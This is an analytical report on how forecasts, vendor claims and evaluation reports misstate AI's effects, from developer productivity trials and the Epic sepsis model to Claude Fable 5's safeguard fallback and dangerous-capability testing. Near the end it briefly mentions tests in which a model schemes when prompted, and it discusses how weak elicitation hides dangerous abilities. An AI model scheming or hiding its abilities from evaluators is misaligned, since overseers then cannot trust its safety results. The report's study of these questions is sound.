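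Neither result covers everyone who might use a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Some laboratory work may also require less manual labor. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, leading models matched or exceeded experts. One of them, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that joined pieces of DNA. But in the Active Site trial, participants with access to models, including o4-mini, did no better at joining DNA by hand than those without.

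### Software developers and their own speed

The 19% slowdown that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites for experienced programmers comes from a trial by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They had to define the tasks before the flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task.

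The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so that a value of −0.2 means that tasks took 20% less time. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
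| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

All the forecasts were wrong about the direction of the effect. The experts had read a detailed description of the study and were still further off than the developers. The developers' second estimate is more surprising, because they made it after months of working with and without the tools. It differed from their first estimate by four minutes, and the first was 43 minutes too low.

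The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. Even the lower end is far from the developers' belief that they had saved 20% of their time. The result applies to experienced people working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues warn that it does not show that AI is useless in other settings or predict the effect of later models.

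METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task took.

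The developers' forecast of a 24% saving was wrong in early 2025, but it falls inside the interval for the returning developers a few months later. They may have misjudged how much the tools were helping them at the time while correctly anticipating how the tools would improve.

People still report much larger gains than any of these trials found. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The same people were also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expects speed estimates to exceed value estimates because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

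Nobody timed the respondents' work, so the survey cannot show how far these answers are from the truth. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking they were more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, but notes that they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

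### Future systems and present ones

In 2022, the tournament's participants forecast how good AI systems would be by 2025. Their forecasts do not count as understatements, because nobody could yet test those systems. A developer who says that a tool saves time, or a virologist who predicts how well novices will do with existing models, is judging a system that already exists. If a test finds a smaller effect than they claimed, they have overstated it.

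The Active Site participants also judged how useful current language models were. Between the second and eighth weeks, those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models did help. Hong and colleagues found that both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the change probably did not come from one group having a harder time. The participants without models were comparing their own difficulties with an imagined assistant, and a reviewer who has never used a product may overrate it for the same reason.

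The benchmark forecasts were mostly about future systems, and the forecasts of practical effects were about present ones, so either subject or timing could explain why the errors ran in opposite directions. Two cases suggest that the subject of a forecast matters more than how far ahead it looks. The virology test forecasts were too low, although o3 reached the threshold only months later. The green technology forecasts looked two years ahead, concerned practical results and were too high. This is thin evidence, and the second case is not about AI.

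Forecasts of AI's practical effects several years ahead would help settle the matter. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for some after revealing the trial's results. The median forecaster expected 7% of novices with language models to complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

One explanation is that test scores rise faster than practice changes. Evaluators can test a new model as soon as it comes out, but people need time to learn what it is good for, and companies need time to build tools around it. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, and that the trial may therefore underestimate how much the models could help people who had longer to adapt. The test questions may also be easier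 than the work they represent, since models score markedly lower on *LABBench2* (2026) than on its predecessor, which framed biology tasks less realistically.

METR's developer experiments fit this explanation, because the measured effect moved from a loss towards a gain within a year. But the tools had also improved, so it is unclear how much of the change came from better models and how much from more practice. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which is evidence against practice alone having helped.

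A second possible explanation is tacit skill, the part of a craft that people learn by watching and doing. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The much larger gains in the computer-based study also support this explanation. The results for individual tasks fit it less well. Experts had expected cell growth to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. It was also the task on which models seemed to help most. The models did worst at joining DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, a failure of knowledge that manual skill could not have fixed.

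Users may also get less from a model than it can provide. In the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often scored higher than novices who had their help. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem. Uploading more images did not predict success at growing cells, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

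Small samples explain part of the Active Site result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the group without models, at 7.8% against 6.6%. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap between forecast and result. If the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the model group would have completed the sequence, but only four did.

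Finally, the optimism may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. They may simply expect whatever is being tested to work. This would explain the forecasts for the laboratory and developer trials, but not the low forecasts of benchmark scores.

### Which forecasters to ask

Domain experts forecast the four AI results in the tournament more accurately than superforecasters did, but superforecasters were more accurate on the Active Site trial. In the METR trial, the developers, who knew their own projects, were less wrong than either group of outside experts. On the virology test, both experts and generalists expected the result years later than it came.

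These rankings may reflect caution more than knowledge. Superforecasters gave lower numbers than the experts both times, which made them less accurate when AI systems did better than expected and more accurate when the systems did worse. The developers also gave a lower forecast than the outside experts. Across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, Forecasting Research Institute researchers found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts on their own subjects. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Expertise and forecasting skill did matter, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

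Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between these groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecast. It also seemed to do slightly better than a rule that predicts no change, which individual forecasters failed to beat, but it did not beat a rule that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favored both rules, so their success does not show that extending a trend is the best way to forecast AI.

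A median removes the effect of a few extreme forecasts, but it can't correct an error that most people share. The median of all 77 forecasts for the Active Site trial was still 22 percentage points too high for the group with language models, and it was less accurate than the median of the superforecasters alone. When the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, their estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together, but no one can yet tell whether the estimates also became more accurate. In the tournament, the people with the best short-term records held no distinctive view of long-term risks, so a good record on short-term questions helps little in deciding whose warnings about AI to believe.

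## Deployed products tested against what buyers and regulators were told

Most buyers of AI products rely on a seller's figures or a regulator's approval. Outsiders have later tested some of these products, including hospital software, weapon scanners and a tool that detects AI-written text. Many of these tests found that the product performed worse than the seller had claimed, but part of the gap often came from differences in how the seller and the outsiders tested it.

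### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released one such tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model uses data in a patient's record to update a risk score every 15 minutes.

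Epic's documentation reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. For a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and a randomly chosen patient without it,

AUROC = P(the patient with sepsis has the higher score)

with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. The researchers also examined what would happen if the hospital sent an alert at every score of 6 or higher, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. Their figures imply these counts:

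| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases (843 of 2,552), a share known as its *sensitivity*. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis (843 of 6,971), so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught. Those 183 might have benefited from a warning, but the model flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each of them.

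The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the model's AUROC of 0.63 as sorting patients correctly "63% of the time". A reader could mistake this for the share of patients the model classified correctly. At the alert threshold, the model classified about 80% of hospitalizations correctly. A model that never raised an alarm would have classified about 93% correctly, because sepsis is uncommon.

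### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had defined sepsis differently and that its analysis was not wrong. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by detecting from the record that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

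Epic's figure therefore measured how well the model recognized sepsis that doctors had also recognized. A hospital that wants to find cases its doctors are missing needs a different test. If it relies on Epic's figure instead, it makes an error of scope, even though the figure is accurate for the task Epic tested.

Jercich reports Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the system as a hospital would before using it. It also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whose treatment was late.

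The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but could not have caught more than 33% of the cases. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, although a hospital would have to decide whether finding them was worth the false alarms.

Later studies at other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 hospital encounters at 11 sites, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. AUROCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

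None of these studies recorded what hospitals expected when they adopted the model. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, so many may have relied on Epic's figure. We can reasonably infer that they overestimated the model, but the direct evidence concerns Epic's claim.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each health system can tune with its own patient data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

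A reviewer who uses the 2021 study to dismiss the new version therefore understates what it can do. But the old results were still relevant to many hospitals. By Epic's count, more than 100 organizations still used the old version in August 2025, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

The new version still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

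The result also depends on which patients a test includes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing staff its scores. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. In 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis. Counting only patients admitted from the emergency department lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition used to train the model. The vendor or a critic could therefore truthfully report either 0.94 or 0.75 for the same software in the same hospitals.

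### Six of Epic's models compared

Sepsis prediction is the best-known case, but Epic sells other prediction models too. Patel and colleagues found 22 outside studies of its tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. For six models they could compare Epic's own figure with an outside one:

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
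| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care needs | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Every outside figure is lower than Epic's, but two of the six are lower by only 0.01. The choice of patients partly explains some of the larger gaps. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model included only people with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third tested it on adults aged 65 or older and found 0.82, about halfway between those results and Epic's figure. In one readmission study, which covered only patients receiving antibiotics outside the hospital, the model did little better than chance.

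These comparisons show that a vendor's claim can hold for one model and fail for another, so a buyer would need outside evidence on each model. They cover only one vendor, and only the models researchers chose to test, so they don't give an error rate for medical AI.

### Weapon scanners in schools

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases against companies over what they said their AI products could do. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about its Express scanner, a walk-through device that is supposed to tell weapons from harmless objects. More than 800 schools in 40 states had installed the scanner.

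According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv later advised schools to divert harmless items by hand and add conveyor belts, which made the system more like metal detectors.

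Evolv also advertised a report on the scanner as "third party validation". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the testing organization to remove negative findings. If so, a school that asked for independent evidence could have received a report that Evolv helped shape.

Evolv settled these allegations before a court could rule on them. According to PYMNTS's *FTC*, Evolv replied that the agency had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint's allegation that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. The missed knife shows that the claim to detect all weapons was false, but not how often the scanner misses one.

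A trial of AI weapons scanners in New York's subway in the summer of 2024 did not measure sensitivity, the share of weapons the scanners detect. City & State (2024) reports 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans (4.3%). The scanners also found 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. There may have been no guns to detect, though the headline could suggest that the scanners missed some. Riders could also decline the scan and enter through another turnstile, as Sommerfeldt notes in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways*. To measure sensitivity, testers would have had to send a known number of weapons through the scanners.

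The false alarm rate was far lower than the 50% reported at the school. Both figures may be right, because the school had raised the scanner's sensitivity and students carry laptops and binders that can set it off. A buyer with different visitors or settings could not safely rely on either figure.

### A detector of AI-written text

Workado sold a tool that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traces this figure to a model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results. The 98.3% figure was for academic text, but Workado advertised it to customers who mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The company had not tested the tool on such writing. When the students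 tested their model on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, their best result was 74.5%.

The FTC made its own error when it announced the case in April 2025. Its press release gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". According to the complaint, 53.2% was the share of AI-written texts that the tool correctly identified, so the figure doesn't include its results on human writing.

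If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the share of human texts it got right, s, follows from

(0.532 + s) ÷ 2 = 0.745

so s is about 0.96. Out of 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human texts, the model would flag 532 of the first group and about 42 of the second. A coin toss would flag about 500 of each. About 93% of the flagged texts would be AI-written, but a third of the texts it passed as human would be too. On that assumption, Workado greatly overstated the tool's accuracy, and the FTC understated it when correcting the claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) is more careful and applies the 53% only to AI-generated text.

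### Medical devices as a group

Reviews of medical devices come closer to providing a rate than these single cases do, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has allowed onto the market and a summary for most of them.

*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 software-heavy devices cleared between November 2021 and March 2022 with their FDA summaries. For 15 devices (12.6%), the marketing used AI-related language but the summary did not mention AI capabilities. For another eight (6.7%), the marketing hinted at AI with words such as "smart". For the other 96, the marketing and the summary were consistent.

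The mismatch rate depends on which devices are counted. Of the 96 consistent devices, 52 had no mention of AI in either their marketing or their summaries. Excluding those and the eight unclear cases leaves 59 devices, and the 15 mismatches are about 25% of them. The study compares descriptions and does not test whether the devices work. A device may use AI that its summary doesn't mention, and a device whose marketing matches its summary may still be inaccurate.

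Other reviews examine the evidence for the devices. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that this route does not require a prospective test on people, which would follow patients forward from the start of the study. The maker of a new device can claim equivalence to an older one that also lacked good clinical evidence.

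*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. The FDA's documents reported at least some study details for 368 of them (53.3%). Six of those 368 (1.6%) had a reported randomized trial. The median sample size was 300 among the 323 devices for which one was available. Only 31 of the 691 devices (4.5%) had demographic information on the people studied, so a hospital often could not tell whether those people resembled its own patients.

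A newer review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), uses a stricter standard and finds that about 0.2% of the devices were tested for whether patients fared better. The two reviews measured different things, so the drop from 0.9% does not show that the evidence is getting worse. An algorithm that has not been tested on patient outcomes can still read scans accurately.

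These percentages do not measure how often claims are overstated. If nobody has published a suitable test, a maker's claim may be true, false or too cautious. A hospital goes beyond the evidence if it treats clearance as proof that a device will help its patients, but no one has counted how many hospitals do this.

### Why reviewers assume a product works

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that officials, scholars and journalists often ask whether an AI system is fair, explainable or open to misuse before they ask whether it works. They call this the *functionality assumption*. An audit of a hiring tool, for example, may check that it selects enough people from each protected group but not whether its scores predict who will do the job well.

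Sellers have an obvious reason to encourage the assumption that AI systems work. Critics can reinforce it too when they warn that a system will manipulate voters or control what people buy, because they presume it is good enough to do so. Official documents can also leave the assumption unquestioned. Raji and colleagues cite a review of AI ethics guidelines which found that few of them acknowledged that a system might not work as advertised.

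Reviewers may also lack the expertise to check a result. In 2015, the company that ran English tests for foreign students in Britain used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take the exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which handles immigration, began cancelling visas even though it could not validate the results and had not yet asked an expert about the quality of the voice evidence.

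Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, but only some won by disproving the accusation, so the error rate can't be worked out from the appeals. The documented failure is that officials acted on the results before they knew how reliable the system was.

Even buyers who look for test results may not learn which settings the results depend on. When the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition service at its default setting to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, the service falsely matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%. At least one police client said it did not know it needed to change the default. Epic also objected to the threshold its critics used. To judge such an objection,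 a reviewer needs to know which setting customers use.

The opposite assumption can be just as misleading. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people who raised concerns about language models tended to dismiss practical limitations, such as the models' poor handling of misspellings and negation. A reviewer who still assumed those limits in late 2026 would be relying on evidence from models several generations old.

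### Why enforcement cases mostly involve overstatement

The law that the FTC enforces helps explain why its cases concern overstatements rather than understatements. It prohibits misleading claims that matter to a consumer's decision, and sellers rarely advertise a product as worse than it is. The agency need not prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. But a school that wrongly rejects a good scanner or a newspaper that wrongly dismisses a product would not prompt such a case, because neither is selling the product. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common understatements are.

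Collections of AI failures have a similar bias. Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept the 283 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. This is a sensible way to study how systems fail, but it excludes systems that worked better than people expected.

Outside validation studies can produce favorable or unfavorable results, and studies of Epic's models produced both. The products tested are still not a random sample, because researchers may be more likely to choose ones that are widely used or already under suspicion.

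### Driverless taxis in California

The abilities of driverless taxis seem to have been both overstated and understated. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials. That October, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators.

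The crash revealed a dangerous limitation, since the car moved off with a person trapped underneath. It is weaker evidence that officials had overestimated Cruise's overall safety, because they had not published an expected crash rate to compare with the actual one, and a single crash is not enough to estimate a rate. The regulator also based the suspension partly on what Cruise had told it, which is separate from how well the cars drove.

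Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. But in an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, about six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one.

The survey measured fear of and trust in self-driving cars generally, so it doesn't show whether people underestimate Waymo's safety. A person can be afraid of flying and still know that it is safer than driving. To measure underestimation, researchers would have to ask people how often they think Waymo's cars crash and compare the answers with the actual crash record.

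## Evaluation reports and how they mislead their readers

Developers publish test results with each new model, often in a document called a *system card*, and independent evaluators add their own within days. A reader can draw a false conclusion from a correct number in these reports, usually by applying the number to something the evaluators did not test, such as a different model, the same model with better tools, or a whole profession.

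### Two models under one name

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A few days later, a US government order led it to withdraw the model for some weeks. Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Programs called classifiers screened each request for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and stopped flagged requests from reaching Fable 5.

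In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answered instead of Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Developers who connected their own software got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback. The switch was easy to miss because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

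Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the evaluation company met so many refusals that it ran its tests with the fallback on. It also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback on and ranked second among the models tested. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

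If both scores come from the same set of answers, they also reveal roughly how well each model did. Let r be the share of questions that went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's right answers made up 55.56% of the full set, and Opus 4.8's made up the other 37.62 points. Neither model can have given more right answers than it had questions, so

37.62% ≤ r ≤ 44.44%

Fable 5 therefore correctly answered at least 55.56 ÷ (100 − 37.62), or 89%, of the questions it received, and Opus 4.8 correctly answered at least 37.62 ÷ 44.44, or 85%, of those it received. A reader who takes 55.56% as a measure of Fable 5's scientific knowledge greatly underestimates that knowledge. The 89% is not a fair measure of how Fable 5 would do on the whole test either, because the classifiers targeted biology and chemistry, which probably left it with mostly physics.

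Each published score is true of a particular product. The 93.18% describes Fable 5 with the fallback on, which is close to what a student would get by asking science questions in Anthropic's app. The 55.56% describes what a developer would get with the fallback off. An official can't learn from either score what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

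The choice of scoring rule matters much more on some tests than on others. The figures for two later models come from Vals AI (2026) on Claude Opus 5 and from its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback answers scored as failures | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
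| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 84.64% | 81.27% | 3.37 |
| Opus 5, Vals Index (overall) | 74.82% | 74.47% | 0.35 |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |

The fallback would matter a great deal to a biology department choosing a model, but a reviewer who saw only the overall index would conclude that it hardly mattered.

Other evaluators handled the problem differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a single blended score and reported that about 8% of the tasks in its index had gone to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's figure was fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because Artificial Analysis counted test tasks, many of them scientific, while Anthropic counted ordinary sessions. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, did not run its verified evaluations because Anthropic required users to let it keep their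 prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures don't quite match the evaluators' statement that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which would make the overall rate 21%. The 22.0% may leave out some tasks or weight them differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% overall, two points above Fable 5's overall rate and about one point above Fable 5's rate on the tasks it did alone.

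Scores that include safeguards also go out of date when the company adjusts those safeguards. According to a change log in Anthropic's system card, the company altered one safeguard, on the development of advanced language models, so that it now routes requests to an Opus model. Rankings can become outdated even when the score stays the same. Fable 5's 93.18% on GPQA Diamond later ranked tenth on Vals AI's own list.

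### Whether a low score shows that a model is safe

Companies also test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They often conclude from the results that a model is safe to release. Critics object that the companies seldom explain how the results support that conclusion, and that the testing is too weak for a low score to be good evidence that a model lacks these abilities.

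The second objection follows from the fact that a test gives a lower bound. Let L be the measured score, C the best score the model could reach and T the score at which it would become dangerous. A company that finds L < T wants to conclude that C < T. But all it knows is that L ≤ C, so it also needs a limit on how much better testing could raise the score. If that limit is m, the conclusion holds only when

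L + m < T

Company reports in 2025 often left T unstated and gave little information from which a reader could estimate m.

Some evidence suggests that m can be large. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported a score of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the previous model. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for that previous model on the same tasks. The two testers' scores for the previous model therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic replied that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, which may be true, but it did not explain why.

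The number of attempts can matter as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed on exactly this basis. It reasoned that developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. It later gave models a single attempt on such tasks, as OpenAI did.

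Whether to use a model's success rate on a single attempt or its chance of succeeding at least once in ten depends on whether the user can recognize a success. A hacker can try ten break-ins and see which one works, so the ten-attempt figure is the better measure of the danger. A patient who gets ten diagnoses cannot tell which one is correct, so the single-attempt rate is more relevant.

Developers also argue that some tests are useful even if the scores are imperfect. Anthropic described one set of computer security exercises as covering skills that any seriously dangerous model would need. If a model lacks them, it is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much. This is a sound way to rule out a danger, but only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the skills. Meta's first test of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows did not meet that condition and missed most of what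 the model could do. Meta correctly concluded that the model was not a serious threat, but its evidence could not support that conclusion.

Companies sometimes leave their conclusions unexplained even when their models score high. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored close to the maximum on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why these results placed o3 below that line. DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Opus 4, applying stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the danger.

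Later evidence gives OpenAI some support. In the Active Site trial, access to o3 and other models did not clearly help novices with the core laboratory tasks. The results do not justify the original reasoning, because nobody had them in 2025 and the trial did not test people with biology training.

*The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that alarming results attract press coverage and can help a developer by implying that its model is powerful. The essay also describes a "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that looks like either animal. When a test shows that a model will scheme if prompted to, people who were already worried see a dangerous ability, while others see a model that followed its instructions. Both groups have read the result correctly. They disagree about how often the model would scheme in ordinary use, and a test that drew out more of the model's ability would not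 settle that.

### How much more a model does with better tools

The test setup still affects the scores of newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. EconoTimes (2026) reports that ARC Prize recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", an alternative way of connecting the model to the test. OpenAI highlighted the higher figure in its announcement.

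By this report's definition, saying that Astra fails a third of the test understates what it can do, because its performance is almost perfect on the best available test. But a buyer whose software resembles the standard setup may get something closer to 62.7%. Comparing Astra with a rival is also misleading if only the rival's score comes from the standard setup.

Many models can work longer on a problem if the user pays for it, and a change in this effort setting can be enough to reorder the leading models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort. One step below the maximum, it tied with its closest rivals at 62. A reader could therefore accurately conclude from the same index either that Fable 5.2 is the best model or that the top models are equal, depending on the setting.

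Larger changes appear on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, that an AI agent can complete as well as a paid professional did. At the index's release in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026.

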